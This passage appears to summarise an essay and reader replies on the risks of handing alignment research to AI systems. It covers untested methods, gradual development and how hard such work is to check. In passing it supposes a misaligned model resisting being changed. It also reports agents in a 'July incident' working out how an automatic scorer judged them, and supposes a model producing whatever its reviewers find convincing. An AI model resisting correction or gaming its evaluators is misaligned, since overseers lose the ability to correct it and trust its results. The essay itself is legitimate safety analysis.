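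The same essay objects that the plan applies an untried method to a problem of unknown difficulty, with no second attempt if it fails. It compares this with Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's steam vehicle of 1769. Earlier steam engines pumped water and didn't need brakes, so Cugnot didn't fit any, and he allegedly drove into a wall. Methods that work on one AI system might similarly lack something that only a more capable system needs.

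One reader replied that AI develops more gradually than this, because companies will train many slightly weaker systems before they train a superintelligence, and it would be odd if a new catastrophic problem appeared at every step. This is a fair criticism of the essay's claim that disaster is likely, but a single unexpected problem at the wrong step would be enough to cause one. Another reader asked whether an imperfectly aligned model might try to correct itself, as a person tries to break bad habits. It might, but only towards the goal its developers had actually given it. If that goal was based on a slightly wrong idea of human flourishing, the model would get better at pursuing the wrong idea and might resist being changed.

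Checking the results is the hardest part. Isabelle can check a model's proof about a kernel, but there is no such checker for a paper arguing that a new training method makes models honest. The essay points out that the more of this work people hand over to AI, the harder it is for them to tell whether it is succeeding. The agents in the July incident worked hard to figure out how an automatic scorer judged them, and a model doing safety research might similarly learn to produce whatever its reviewers find convincing.

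People can reduce this risk by giving AI systems the parts of the research that are easiest to check, such as machine-checked proofs, searches for flaws in monitoring software, and experiments that other teams can repeat. The rest needs slow human review, which a deadline creates pressure to rush. If a company has promised a solution by March and its AI systems deliver a persuasive one in February, its managers will want to believe it and will have only a few weeks to find any mistakes.
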